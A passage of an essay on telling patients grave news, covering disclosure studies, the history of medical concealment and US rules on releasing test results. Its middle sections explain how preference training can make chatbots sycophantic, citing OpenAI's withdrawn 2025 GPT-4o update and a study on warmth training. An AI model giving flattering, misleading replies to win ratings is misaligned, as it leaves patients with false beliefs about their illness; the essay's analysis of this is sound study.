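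Later trials in the same series reached similar conclusions, according to *CONNECT4 APOE*, a recent trial comparing telephone and video calls for giving these results, but they too included few carriers. Disclosure may also do harm that mood questionnaires would miss. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer’s Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals*, a review, describes research in which disclosure had bad effects on people's ratings of their own memory and their performance in memory tests. Perhaps people who expect to forget things try less hard to remember them. The review also reports a use for the knowledge, as carriers were more likely than others to plan to buy long-term care insurance.

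### Patients who had talked about dying

Researchers studying dying patients have mostly had to compare those who have had a frank conversation with those who haven't. Between 2002 and 2008, an American team interviewed people with advanced cancer in Connecticut, Texas, Massachusetts and New Hampshire, then followed them. Of the 332 who died during the study, 37% had said at the start that they had discussed with their doctor what care they would want if they were dying. About 8% of these patients had major depression, compared with 6% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The patients who had discussed their care were also no more worried than the others.

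In their last week, only 1.6% of those who had talked were on a ventilator, compared with 11% of those who hadn't, and 4% were in intensive care, compared with 12%. Such aggressive treatment seems to have affected how patients died. The researchers asked someone who had looked after each patient to rate the final week out of ten. The average was 6.4 for patients who had none of the aggressive treatments and 4.6 for those who had three or more. Relatives of patients who had such treatment were more likely to be depressed some months later.

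The patients who had talked were sicker to begin with. They typically lived 95 days after the interview, while the others lived 154. The researchers therefore gave some patients more weight than others so that the two groups matched on severity of illness, length of survival and several other things. This partly separates the effect of the conversation from that of the illness, but it can't correct for differences that nobody measured. For example, a woman who already knows she doesn't want to die on a ventilator is more likely to bring the subject up, and she would probably have avoided the ventilator anyway. Also, the question was about wishes for care, so a patient could answer yes without having heard a prognosis.

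In a second analysis from the same project, 71% of 590 patients wanted to know how long they had to live, but only 18% remembered a doctor giving them an estimate. The typical estimate they remembered was six months. Only half of the 590 would guess how long they had. The typical guess was 48 months among those who didn't remember an estimate and 12 months among those who did, so even patients who remembered the doctor's figure tended to expect to live longer than it suggested. Half of the patients died within about five and a half months.

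Patients who remembered an estimate were sadder than the others, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers allowed for things like age, type of cancer and how ill they were. They were no more anxious, and just as likely to trust their doctor and feel respected.

This evidence relies on patients' memories, which is a weakness, as the Manchester patients who denied being told suggest. If the people who find a prognosis unbearable are also the most likely to forget hearing it, a study like this will count them as not having been told, and its results won't show the harm. The two analyses also share many of their patients, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

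*Elements of End-of-Life Discussions Associated With Patients' Reported Outcomes and Actual End-of-Life Care* avoided the problem by asking cancer specialists, rather than patients, whether they had discussed prognosis, resuscitation, hospice and the preferred place of death with each of 200 people with lung cancer. Discussion of these topics had no significant link with patients' depression, quality of life or the care they received at the end. This fits the American finding that such conversations do little measurable harm, but it counts against the claim that they lead to gentler deaths. Perhaps the effect depends on whether the patient takes in the conversation. Or perhaps, in the American project, patients who wanted less treatment were more likely to have these conversations.

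The best-supported benefit of candour is that patients understand their prognosis better. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, a systematic review, found five studies of whether disclosure is associated with better understanding. All five found that it is, although two of them had some patients in common. Timing disclosure to the patient's readiness may help. In *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer*, some of the most promising results came from a randomised trial in which staff checked whether each patient was ready for the information, both before they began and as they went on. Patients in that trial also kept an accurate understanding for longer.

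Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that candour doesn't harm the average patient much. The Boston trial of the Serious Illness Conversation Guide, which did use random assignment, also supports this. The evidence is much weaker for unusual patients, because a study of a few hundred people would miss a harm that happens to one in a thousand. And 29% of the patients in the American project didn't say they wanted to know how long they had, and nobody has shown that telling them anyway would be safe.

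### Patients prefer the optimist

If candour does patients little harm and most say they want it, we might expect them to think well of candid doctors. In *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion After a More Optimistic vs a Less Optimistic Message*, Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015) tested this by showing 100 people with advanced cancer at a Houston cancer centre two videos of about four minutes each. In both, a doctor talked to a woman who had already had several kinds of chemotherapy and was too weak for more. One doctor told her explicitly that there were no further treatments. The other spoke vaguely about possible future treatments that they might consider if she got stronger.

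The researchers took care to keep everything else the same. Two actors of similar age and appearance played the doctors, and each recorded both scripts. Each script had five empathic statements. The researchers watched the videos without sound to check the body language, and listened without the picture to check the voices. Walter Baile, the SPIKES paper's first author, was on the team, so the candid doctor had expert advice on how to be kind.

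The patients still thought the candid doctor less compassionate. On a scale from 0 (best) to 50 (worst), the typical score was 15 for the optimist and 23 for the candid doctor. Sixty-three patients rated the optimist as trustworthy, compared with 39 for the candid doctor. Credentialing Resource Center's *Bad news=less compassionate physician?* reports that 57 patients preferred the optimist and 22 the candid doctor, which presumably leaves 21 with no preference.

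Because the same patients watched both videos in random order, their own illness and temperament can't explain the difference. Doctors who fear that patients will think badly of them for giving bad news appear to be right. The optimistic doctor may not have said anything false, since it could be true that doctors would consider treatment if the patient in the video got stronger. But if she almost certainly wouldn't, the patients watching rewarded a statement that was true but misleading.

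Patients gave better scores to whichever doctor they saw second, typically 14 against 23 for the first (lower is better), so the order of the videos mattered about as much as what the doctor said. This suggests that their judgements were not very deep. They were also judging a stranger's doctor after four minutes of video. A patient who believes her own doctor's optimism may think less of him three months later if it proves wrong.

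Real patients show a similar pattern. Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), in *Patients’ Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, studied 1,193 people with lung or bowel cancer that had spread. Chemotherapy could give them weeks or months but could not cure them. I.M. Matters' *Majority of patients with newly diagnosed metastatic cancer think that chemotherapy may be curative* (2012) reports that 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with bowel cancer thought it might cure them. Patients who gave their doctor a perfect score for communication had 1.9 times the odds of holding this false belief as those who gave a score below 80 out of 100. If 70% of the low scorers held it, for example, about 82% of those who gave a perfect score would too.

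So patients who rated their doctor's communication highly were more likely not to have understood the most important thing the doctor had to tell them. Weeks and colleagues concluded that doctors may be able to improve patients' understanding, but that patients may then be less satisfied with them.

Their survey can't show why. Vague, cheerful doctors may earn better scores, or hopeful patients may give everyone high marks and also believe in the chemotherapy, whatever the doctor said. The Houston experiment makes the first explanation more believable, because changing the message there changed the scores.

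Other research is more encouraging for candid doctors. The ASCO Post's *Discussion of Cancer Prognosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes a study of 265 patients with advanced cancer and 38 oncologists in New York and California. Patients did not think worse of the relationship in the week after discussing their prognosis, or three months later, and there was some evidence that they felt a stronger sense of working together with the doctor. As in the American project, doctors and patients chose when to have the conversation. A doctor who knows her patient can pick a good moment and then stay with him through what follows, which the actors in Houston couldn't do. Candour may lower a patient's opinion of his doctor at first, but she may be able to earn it back if he keeps seeing her.

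### From ratings to replies

A chatbot usually gets its rating at the first of these moments. Companies train language models partly on people's judgements of which reply is better, and people often make those judgements straight after reading. Usually, people compare pairs of replies to the same question, and the company uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies by how likely people are to prefer them. The company then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

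A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows what this can do to a mild preference. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether chemotherapy will help, and it gives a candid reply half the time and a rosier one the other half. Raters prefer the rosier reply 60% of the time.

A standard reward model assumes that the chance of preferring one reply depends on the gap between the two scores:

chance of preferring the rosier reply = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

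For this to equal 60%, the gap has to be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the training then runs until it finds the best balance between reward and penalty, it changes the odds of a rosy reply like this:

new odds = old odds × e^(gap / penalty weight)

The old odds are 1 to 1. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the new odds are e^4.05, or about 58 to 1.

| Penalty weight | Rosier reply | Candid reply |
|---|---|---|
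| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

With a weight of 1, the chatbot copies the split among the raters. With smaller weights, a modest majority is enough for it to give the preferred reply nearly every time. Even if the chatbot was mostly candid before training, giving the rosier reply only 10% of the time, a weight of 0.1 would raise that to about 87%.

The assumption of 60% isn't extreme, since 72% of the Houston patients who had a preference preferred the optimist. But real training involves far more than two replies, usually stops before it reaches the ideal balance, and rewards other things, including accuracy. If raters notice that the rosier reply is wrong and mark it down, the gap shrinks or reverses. They will notice a lie more easily than a misleading truth, because a rater who checked the optimistic doctor's statements one by one might find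 nothing to correct.

The average also doesn't show how preferences differ between people. A figure of 60% could mean that everyone slightly prefers the rosier reply, or that six people in ten badly want reassurance and four badly want the truth. The reward model learns the same gap between the replies in both cases, so the trained chatbot reassures all ten, whereas a doctor following SPIKES would ask each of them how much they want to know.

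AI researchers call the resulting fault sycophancy, or saying what pleases the user rather than what is accurate. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited sycophancy.

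Training a model to be kind may have a similar effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model rewrote replies in a warmer style. The instructions asked for caring, personal language that acknowledged the user's feelings and offered reassurance, as if to a trusted friend, while keeping every fact unchanged. Models trained on these replies became less reliable and more sycophantic.

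This is surprising if warmth is only a matter of tone. One possible reason is that people who write warmly also tend to agree with their reader, and a model trained on human writing learns both habits together. Another is that the instructions conflict when the facts are bad. It is hard to offer a man with incurable cancer "sincere reassurance and encouragement" about his question without changing the answer.

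The protocols for doctors deal with this by separating empathy from reassurance, with phrases such as "I wish we could". The candid doctor in Houston made as many empathic statements as the optimist, so a person can be warm and accurate in the same four minutes. To get a model to do the same, developers would probably have to train it on replies that deliver bad news warmly, then check that it still gets the facts right. They can also write rules about honesty, but the model's behaviour will also depend on what the ratings reward.

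### Better ratings

One reply is that ratings could be collected later. Someone who liked a rosy answer in January may resent it in June, when he has put off seeing his daughter and is too ill to travel. Feelings about hard news do change with time, or at least people judge it by more than how it felt. The carriers in the Alzheimer's trial were more likely than the others to say that learning their result had affected them badly, but no less likely to say they would take the test again, which a thumbs-down on the day would not have shown.

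Late ratings have their own problem when the illness is fatal, because some of the patients will have died. Suppose a chatbot tells a hundred patients that they will probably live past the summer, and half of them do. A survey in the autumn can reach only the fifty who survived, and they may well be pleased with the forecast. Relatives could answer for the patients who died, and in the American project relatives did report more regret after aggressive treatment. But they would be rating the chatbot's answer partly for its effect on themselves, and many relatives prefer concealment.

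Experts could also rate the replies. A cancer specialist knows that chemotherapy won't cure metastatic bowel cancer, so a rosy reply is less likely to fool her. OpenAI's experience offers some support for this, since a few of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off about the GPT-4o update, while the users who tried it seemed to like it. Expert ratings could also outweigh ordinary ones in the calculation above. If experts prefer the candid reply 70% of the time and the company averages the two sets of scores, the chatbot with a penalty weight of 0.1 gives the candid reply about 90% of the time.

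But many doctors are too optimistic in their forecasts, and many make a prognosis sound better than they think it is. A model trained to please them might learn to shade the truth more skilfully. Doctors also can't tell from a transcript whether this particular man wanted a number.

It might work better to ask patients what they now believe, as well as whether they liked the answer. Weeks and colleagues found the problem with the communication scores because they also asked patients whether the chemotherapy might cure them. A developer could do something similar by having volunteers read a reply and say what they think the treatment can achieve, then scoring the reply partly on whether the volunteers are right. This would catch misleading truths as well as lies, since both leave people with the same false belief.

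However, such a score used alone would push a chatbot to force the facts on everyone, including people who want to hear them slowly or not at all. A fair version would first record what the person had asked to know. It would penalize a reply for the person's false belief if they had wanted the truth or if the reply had misled them, but not if the reply left them knowing there was more to ask.

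## What does the reversal show about the stability of ordinary norms?

Ratings record what people approve of now. American doctors' opinion about telling cancer patients their diagnosis reversed within sixteen years, so a system fitted to that opinion would have learned opposite lessons in 1961 and 1977. How worrying this is depends on whether ordinary norms changed or only the doctors' policy did. Ordinary norms are the moral rules that people without special training apply in daily life, such as "don't lie" or "don't hurt someone who is already suffering", and they may be much steadier than the doctors' policy was.

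There are at least three ways to read the reversal, and each predicts something different.

| Reading | What changed | What stayed the same | What we should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| The norm changed | People came to think it wrong to deceive the dying, even kindly | Perhaps only the wish to be kind | Before the 1960s, laypeople accept concealment, even for themselves. Afterwards, people reject kind deception even when they think it spares pain. |
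| Beliefs about harm changed | Doctors stopped thinking that the truth injures patients | "Do not harm the sick" | Both sides argue about harm, and doctors would go back to concealment if telling proved dangerous. |
| Doctors had strayed | A professional custom ended | Ordinary people's view that patients should hear the truth | Nearly all laypeople favour telling throughout, while doctors don't. |

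### Did beliefs about harm change?

Both sides of the old dispute argued about harm. The 1847 committee thought a discouraging word could shorten a life, and Hooker replied that lies did more damage than frankness. According to the encyclopedia article *History of Informed Consent*, "First, do no harm" even promoted the idea that doctors had a duty not to disclose, because disclosure risked a bad outcome. A doctor in 1961 and a doctor in 1977 could have agreed on that principle and differed only about what a frightened patient can bear.

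But the doctors changed their policy before anyone had good evidence about harm. Novack's respondents also thought research was less likely to sway them than Oken's respondents had. If they told patients the truth only because they believed it was harmless, a study showing harm should have mattered a lot to them. Perhaps they were confident about what such a study would find. But they also all endorsed the patient's right to know, which gave them a reason to tell the truth without waiting for a study.

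That belief looks like a recent moral change within the profession. *History of Informed Consent* describes a study from the late 1960s in which half of the doctors thought it medically proper to remove a woman's breast with no authorisation except the general form she had signed on entering hospital, but only 30% thought it ethically proper. So at least a fifth of them thought it medically proper but did not call it ethically proper, and they seem to have been using two standards, one from their profession and one from somewhere else.

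### Had doctors strayed from the ordinary norm?

If the other standard was the ordinary one, doctors had departed from a norm that everyone else still held. Surveys from the 1950s support this, since large majorities of patients wanted to know. Medical oaths support it too. The philosopher Sissela Bok examined many of them and, according to The Spectator (1979), found only one practitioner, in the sixteenth century, who had made a practice of telling patients the truth. Tolstoy's story *The Death of Ivan Ilyich* (1886), which Drane discusses, is further support. The dying man is tormented most by everyone around him pretending that he is merely ill, and Tolstoy evidently expected readers to sympathise.

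Laypeople also hid bad news. Arria was a wife and mother, and the father who told his wife that their daughter had hurt a finger was a farmer. In *Methods of Ethics*, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1874) tried to set out the morality of ordinary people, which he called common sense. He reported that most people would readily lie to an invalid if they saw no other way to hide news that might cause "a dangerous shock". If he was right, doctors who lied to the dying were following an ordinary norm. But Sidgwick had no survey, and he didn't report what people would want to hear if they were ill themselves.

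The polls of the American public don't fit any of the readings neatly. Between 1948 and 1962, support for telling people they had cancer stayed at around 60%. If the norm changed later, most people should still have accepted concealment in those years. If beliefs about harm were changing, support might have begun to rise. If doctors had strayed from a norm that everyone else held, support should have been nearly unanimous. Even so, public support was about six times as high as support among Oken's doctors, so the profession and the public clearly disagreed.

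A possible explanation is that ordinary people believed both that people are entitled to the truth about their own lives and that you shouldn't inflict useless pain on someone who can't bear it. Bowen's patients, asked about themselves, may have thought of their right to the truth, while poll respondents, asked about "a person", may have thought of the norm against useless pain. This is a guess, because the surveys asked different people, but the families Li interviewed in China reasoned in much the same way.

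If the guess is right, the biggest change between 1961 and 1977 was in who decides whether a patient can bear the truth. Doctors and relatives used to decide, and now the patient usually does. This is a real moral change, but a narrower one than a new belief in honesty would be.

The reversal also hasn't happened everywhere. In a questionnaire Aljubran describes, most American doctors and patients agreed that a patient should hear of an incurable cancer before the family does, but only a minority of Japanese doctors and patients did. The patient samples were small, at 60 Americans and 65 Japanese. Still, Japanese doctors seem to have broadly shared their patients' view on this question.

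### Pernick and Katz

Historians disagree about whether American doctors had a tradition of honesty with patients. Martin Pernick, who studied a wide range of nineteenth-century sources for the presidential commission on bioethics, concluded in 1982 that telling the truth and seeking consent had long been part of an "indigenous medical tradition". Jay Katz, a psychiatrist who taught at Yale Law School, concluded almost the opposite. His book *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient* (1984) describes a silence lasting from Hippocrates to his own time, and the encyclopedia article by Katz and Holder calls disclosure and consent "alien to medical practice".

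Doležal (2016), in *Informovaný souhlas*, a Czech article on the history of informed consent, points out that Pernick and Katz relied on essentially the same evidence. They disagreed about what to count. Pernick counted doctors who told patients the truth and got their agreement, even if the doctor had decided on the treatment alone. Katz looked for shared decisions. He never claimed that doctors didn't talk, and Taffs, Kerridge and Lipworth (2023), in *The silent world of assisted reproduction*, quote his explanation that doctors had not used words to "invite patients' participation in sharing the burden of making joint decisions".

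Benjamin Rush, an eighteenth-century American doctor, shows how Pernick and Katz could both be right. He wanted patients to understand their treatment, but he advised doctors to give way only on small matters and "maintain an inflexible authority" where life was at stake. He belongs to a tradition of openness by Pernick's standard, but is silent on what matters to Katz. Surgeons' records are similarly ambiguous. They show surgeons asking permission since at least the mid-nineteenth century, but *History of Informed Consent* attributes this largely to worries about reputation and lawsuits, and to the difficulty of operating on someone who objects.

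Doležal mostly sides with Katz, but Pernick's account helps most with the question of stability by explaining why his doctors were open. They believed that knowledge was good for most patients' health. A doctor who tells the truth as treatment will stop when he thinks it will do harm, and a dying patient is the obvious case. So the same norm could support both a tradition of openness and the concealment of fatal prognoses. Katz couldn't find the idea that a patient should hear the truth because the decision is his, whatever the effect on his health.

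Katz's evidence also suggests that a custom can persist after the rule behind it is dropped. The AMA repeated Percival's advice about gloomy forecasts in its codes of 1903 and 1912, then dropped it in 1957 without replacing it with a duty to tell. Four years later, most of the doctors in Oken's study were still following it. Some of this silence has lasted much longer. Taffs and colleagues interviewed Australian fertility patients and professionals in 2020 and 2021, and one doctor said the key with patients likely to need several rounds of treatment was to "keep them on the treadmill".

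### Sidgwick's exception and Bok's attack on it

Philosophers had mostly allowed doctors to lie to patients about a fatal diagnosis. *Information Disclosure, Ethical Issues of* reports that until the late twentieth century, philosophers often used this case as a standard exception to honesty. Kant was stricter, and argued that it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer looking for his victim.

Sidgwick used the exception to show that honesty can't be an absolute rule. He argued that once we admit it is ever right to lie out of kindness, we can decide which other such lies are right only by weighing each one's benefit against the damage it does to trust. He also considered an objection close to Hooker's, that if everyone knew lies were sometimes justified, nobody would believe them. Sidgwick replied that losing confidence in what others say is not necessarily an evil. That may be true when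 someone asks a question he has no right to ask, but a patient has a right to ask about his own illness, and he needs to be able to believe good news from his doctor.

Bok attacked the exception in *Lying: Moral Choice in Public and Private Life* (1978). Queensborough Community College's *Chapter 6*, a teaching guide, lists the arguments she answered: that patients can't understand the truth, that they don't want it, and that it may harm them by destroying hope. Bok replied that defenders of concealment exaggerated the harm, that patients generally do want to know, and that the benefits of an informed and cooperative patient outweigh the risks. As for understanding, a doctor who can't convey the whole truth can still choose not to mislead the patient.

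Up to this point Bok was disputing facts, and Sidgwick could have accepted her conclusion without changing his method. But his method leaves the weighing to the person who wants to lie, and Bok thought liars did it badly because they tend to overrate their own good motives and overlook the harm to everyone else. She proposed considering the lie from the deceived person's position and asking whether reasonable people would accept the excuse in a public debate. A doctor can easily persuade himself that calling a tumour a "lesion" is kind, but he would find it harder to defend the practice if he had to announce it to his patients.

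Bok's book appeared after Novack had collected his answers, so it can't have caused the reversal he found. Philosophers seem to have followed doctors on this question, first in allowing lying to patients and then in condemning it.

### Where kind deception survives

Kind deception continues in dementia care, which suggests that people have not simply come to reject it. A woman with advanced dementia may ask every afternoon when her husband, who died ten years ago, is coming home. If a carer tells her that he is dead, she may grieve as though she were hearing it for the first time, and then ask again the next day. Some carers tell her instead that he is at work.

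The usual reasons for telling the truth are weak here. She can't use the news to plan anything, and she won't remember it long enough to come to terms with it. She is less likely than Hooker's patients to discover the lie, though she might when her mind is clearer, and a daughter who overhears it may wonder what else the staff lie about. Often the carer can avoid both the lie and the painful news by asking the woman to talk about her husband. None of this justifies hiding a dementia diagnosis from someone in the early stages, who can still make a will and say how she wants others to treat her later.

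Placebos are harder to defend. A doctor who gives a patient an inert pill and lets him think it is a drug is deceiving someone who could understand the truth and act on it. According to The New York Review of Books, Bok warned that the practice "can spread from therapy and diagnosis to experimentation", and the reviewer thought doctors might also move from sugar pills to less harmless ones. The AMA now expects doctors to use placebos only if the patient has agreed. Some trials have found that patients can feel better on pills they know are inert, which would remove the main excuse for the deception if the finding holds up.

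Some ethicists still defend deceiving patients. In *Deception and the Clinical Ethicist*, Meyers (2021) argues that ethicists who advise hospitals should sometimes actively take part in the deception. He builds on Bok's own analysis of lying, so accepting much of that analysis evidently doesn't settle every case.

Emma Levine, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, has tested which kinds of lies people accept. In one experiment, described by Chicago Booth, a manager knows that an employee will lose his job within the month. The employee drops in on a Friday afternoon to ask about the company's reorganisation. Just under 23% of participants thought the manager could lie to him, but 52% thought so when the employee was getting married the next day.

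Levine's explanation is that people accept a lie when it prevents unnecessary harm, that is, when the truth would hurt and the hearer couldn't learn from it or act on it. The employee can look for another job after the honeymoon, so hearing the news on Friday would mainly spoil his wedding. Most participants approved of such lies whether they imagined themselves as the liar, the person lied to or an observer. One participant wanted people to tell her that a loved one had died peacefully, even if it wasn't true.

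Her research identified eight situations in which most people accept lying, including when the hearer is emotionally fragile, would find the truth confusing or is near death. Fragility and confusion both fit the woman with dementia. The exception for people near death resembles the old medical one, but it also covers lies about things other than the prognosis, such as Arria's lie about her son. By Levine's test, a man with months to live should hear his prognosis because he can use it, but the case for telling him is weaker in his last hours. This may partly explain why the Americans Pugh and Kahane surveyed favored full disclosure much more for a man with years to live than for a woman with weeks.

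The norm that excused doctors for withholding cancer diagnoses in 1961 may still exist. Patients then had fewer treatments to choose from, so doctors could more easily see the diagnosis as painful and of no use to patients. Better treatment made knowing the diagnosis more useful. But the old policy was mistaken about many patients, who had wills to write and children to provide for whether or not doctors could treat them.

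Levine has also asked doctors and patients about bad prognoses that are uncertain. The doctor could share all the information and explain the uncertainty, say nothing until she knew more, or make the prognosis sound better than it was. In an interview for Hidden Brain's *When It's Okay to Lie*, Levine said that both groups thought honesty was the most ethical option, but doctors preferred silence to false hope, while patients preferred the reverse. She gave no figures, and saying nothing is not the same as openly withholding information.

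Levine had experienced such a silence herself. During an ultrasound at 40 weeks of pregnancy, the technician went quiet and studied one spot for a while. When Levine asked whether everything was okay, the technician said only that the doctor would talk to her, and Levine began to cry. Her son had fluid in his kidneys, but until the doctor came she could imagine anything.

Even lies that people welcome have a downside. Levine says that someone who learns of a kind lie may trust the liar more to be helpful, but will be less likely to believe what the liar says. This tradeoff is worse for a doctor than for a friend who praises the soup, because a doctor needs her patients to believe her.

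### A chatbot trained in 1961

Suppose a company in 1961 could have built a medical chatbot and trained it on the views of doctors because they knew the most about cancer. The chatbot would have learned to say "lesion" instead of "cancer". Doctors reviewing its replies would mostly have found them kind and responsible.

The formula for preference training shows how much a chatbot's behavior depends on whose views the company used. Suppose we treat each survey as a set of choices between a reply that tells the truth and one that conceals it. The chatbot starts out giving each reply half the time, and the penalty weight is 0.5.

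| Whose views | Share who favour telling | How often the trained chatbot tells |
|---|---|---|
| Oken's doctors | 10% | 1% |
| The American public in 1962 | 60% | 69% |
| Bowen's patients, about themselves | 96.5% | 99.9% |

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody surveyed was comparing replies, and people who didn't clearly favour telling may have thought it depended on the patient. But the same method, applied to Americans of roughly the same period, could have produced a chatbot that nearly always concealed the truth or one that nearly always told it.

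Training of this kind also counts opinions without checking the reasons for them. Hooker had explained in 1849 why the lies didn't work, and Oken himself said in 1961 that the doctors' reasons had no scientific basis. A system fitted to the majority's conclusions would have treated the views of Hooker and Cabot as noise, even though examining the arguments might have revealed that the majority's case was weak.

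Present opinion could contain similar mistakes. A chatbot that fell back on the second choice of today's doctors would stay silent when a prognosis was uncertain, and one that fell back on patients' second choice would offer false hope. Both groups put honesty first, which is reassuring, but they were answering questions about ethics. When patients in Houston rated doctors, they gave the more optimistic one better marks.

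### Would patients' wishes have corrected it?

A defender of training an AI on people's opinions could say that the company's only mistake was asking the wrong people. Patients' wishes were on record by 1961, and a chatbot that asked each user what they wanted to know and took the answer at face value would have told most of them the truth.

But doctors sometimes knew what a patient wanted and ignored it. The baseball player Lou Gehrig was dying of ALS, a disease of the nerves that control the muscles. In March 1940 he wrote to his doctor, "What is your conclusion? And honestly, please." According to *Hope and Reality Lou Gehrig's Way*, the doctor kept stressing the positive with the support of Gehrig's wife, who asked him to "lie like mad". To do better, a chatbot would have needed a rule that the patient's wishes outrank the doctor's judgement and the family's requests. Most doctors of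 the time didn't accept that rule, so the company couldn't have learned it by asking doctors.

Wishes also depend partly on custom. As doctors in Japan began to tell patients the truth, more people said they wanted to know it. A chatbot that follows people's wishes might therefore get fewer requests for the truth in a country where everyone conceals it. But custom can't fully explain what people want, because most American patients wanted to know the truth while their doctors were still concealing it.

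Some patients' wishes are hard to follow even for someone who takes them seriously. Lipkin's philosopher wanted the truth about anything except cancer, which he had. A doctor who respected this by falling silent would probably have given the diagnosis away. Glick's *A dying patient's perspective on truth-telling* describes a 60-year-old farmer whose stomach cancer had spread to his liver. He asked a young doctor how long he had to live, and the doctor said not too much time, because he had a bad illness. Several days later the farmer told him, "This is not the way you should talk to patients." A defender of concealment could say that the farmer hadn't really wanted to know, but he may have wanted a gentler answer. Nobody could tell which from his question alone, so a chatbot that treated every question as a complete instruction could repeat the young doctor's mistake.

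People may also describe their wishes inaccurately when they talk about honesty in general. Levine told Hidden Brain about experiments in which two people tell the same lie, but one has said that lying is always wrong and the other that it is sometimes wrong. Participants judged the first person more moral, even when they themselves thought lying was sometimes ethical. If people admire strict rules they don't follow, a company that asks the public how honest a chatbot should be may get a stricter answer than the same people would want at a bedside. The company would learn more by asking each patient about the specific news he faces, and asking again when that news changes.

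## How do AI systems deliver grave health news today?

A patient in the United States can now learn that he has cancer before anyone has asked him what he wants to know. Suppose the man with abdominal pain has his scan on a Friday afternoon. The radiologist finishes the report at six, and the man gets a notification on his phone that he has a new test result. He opens the patient portal, his hospital's app for viewing his records, and reads that he has a pancreatic mass "with multiple hepatic metastases". His doctor has gone home, so he pastes the report into a chatbot and asks whether it is serious.

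### Results that arrive before the doctor

The federal rules behind this come from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and forbid "information blocking", which means interfering with access to electronic health records without a legal reason. Hospitals don't have to send out results unasked, but they must respond promptly once a patient asks. In practice, a patient may see a result at the same moment as the doctor who ordered it, according to *Are actors (for example, health care providers) expected to release test results* (2021) from ONC, the federal office for health information technology.

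A hospital might want to hold every result for a day so the doctor can read it and call the patient first. ONC's *When would a delay in fulfilling a request for access* (2021) treats such a policy as probable information blocking, however short the delay, and says the exception for preventing harm doesn't cover it.

Hospitals have mostly complied. GovCIO Media & Research's *HHS Considers Updates to Information-Blocking, Access Rule* quotes Deven McGraw, a former federal privacy official, who said that about 93% of results from Epic, a large records system, go out within a day. Trent Rosenbloom of Vanderbilt University, who co-wrote a study of the change, said that patients often saw results before staff did. Messages to staff within six hours of a patient viewing a result doubled. Some of those messages were probably useful, but the increase suggests that many patients read results with nobody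 there to explain them.

AMGA (2025), which represents medical groups, complained to the government that patients had gone to emergency departments over abnormal results that had no medical significance. It also asked the government to accept emotional harm as a reason for delaying results, since the federal rule now accepts only a threat of physical harm. On this point the rule is stricter than the court in *Canterbury*, which kept a narrow therapeutic privilege. But AMGA is asking for a delay of hours or days, while doctors could use the old privilege to withhold information until the patient died.

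Patients' views are less clear than either side suggests. Reynolds (2026), in *The diagnosis came before the doctor called*, cites a survey of more than 2,400 cancer patients, most of whom would rather hear a diagnosis from their doctor than from a portal. But a patient can prefer that and still object to a rule that stops her from looking at her results. Patients also filed most of the roughly 2,500 complaints the federal office had received by July 2026, though these cover all kinds of records, and people who complain may not be typical.

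The obvious solution is to ask each patient, when ordering the test, whether they want the results delayed. ONC's *Can an actor grant a patient's request to delay the release* (2022) says that a delay is probably allowed if the patient requested it, for as long as the patient and doctor agreed. In August 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed adding patients' preferences to the regulations, and radiologists wanted to be able to ask about them on an ordinary check-in form. In December 2025 the department moved to withdraw the proposal. Doctors can still rely on the guidance, but a law firm's briefing, Reed Smith's *The rise and withdrawal of the Requestor Preferences Exception*, warns that it lacks the legal force of a regulation. A cautious hospital may therefore decide that it is safest never to ask patients.

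### States that make patients wait

Some states instead require a delay for certain results. Kentucky passed a law in 2022 that delays them by 72 hours, and a similar Texas law took effect in September 2025. Both cover pathology and radiology reports that are reasonably likely to show cancer, and tests that might reveal a genetic marker. According to an analysis for the Texas Legislature, learning of cancer "through impersonal electronic means" adds to patients' stress and confusion. The federal rule exempts delays required by state law, so hospitals that follow these laws don't violate it, but the exemption ends after 72 hours.

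In 2026 a bill in the Colorado General Assembly proposed delaying the release of test results to patients by three business days, starting in July 2027. The doctor could waive the delay, and so could a patient who asked to see a particular result at once. This would reverse the federal arrangement, under which patients see everything immediately unless they ask to wait. Both let patients choose, but many people never change a default, so the default will probably determine when most patients see their results.

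In Texas, the man whose report was ready on Friday evening could not read it on the portal until Monday. His doctor would have the weekend to reach him, and if she didn't, he would read it alone. Under the Colorado bill, she would have until Wednesday.

If a hospital delays only the reports that look bad, a patient who knows the law can guess what a missing result means. The Colorado bill avoids this by covering any pathology or radiology report ordered to diagnose or monitor cancer, so good results would be delayed too. But this means that people without cancer would spend three more days afraid of it.

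By late 2026 the federal government was threatening to enforce its information-blocking rule more strictly, but apparently had not yet punished a hospital or doctor. Reed Smith's *Information blocking rules update* reports that no provider had received a public penalty by July. In November HHS finished a separate privacy rule. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule gives hospitals 15 days instead of 30 to answer a request for records and makes transfers to personal health apps free. Hospitals must comply by July 2027. The new deadline will make little difference to scan reports that already appear within hours, but free transfers will make it easier for patients to give their whole record to an app, which may well contain a chatbot.

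### The doctor on the video robot

A 2019 case suggests what people may dislike about hearing such news from a screen. Ernest Quintana, who was 78 and had chronic lung disease, was in intensive care at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California. A machine with a video screen rolled into his room, and a doctor on the screen told him he would probably die within days. He was hard of hearing in one ear and the machine couldn't reach the other side of the bed, so his granddaughter had to repeat the words to him.

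The family already knew he was dying. They objected that a person in the room should have told him, and didn't argue that the doctor should have concealed the prognosis. The hospital said the video call had followed earlier visits by doctors and was not used to deliver the original diagnosis. It also said it regretted falling short of the family's expectations.

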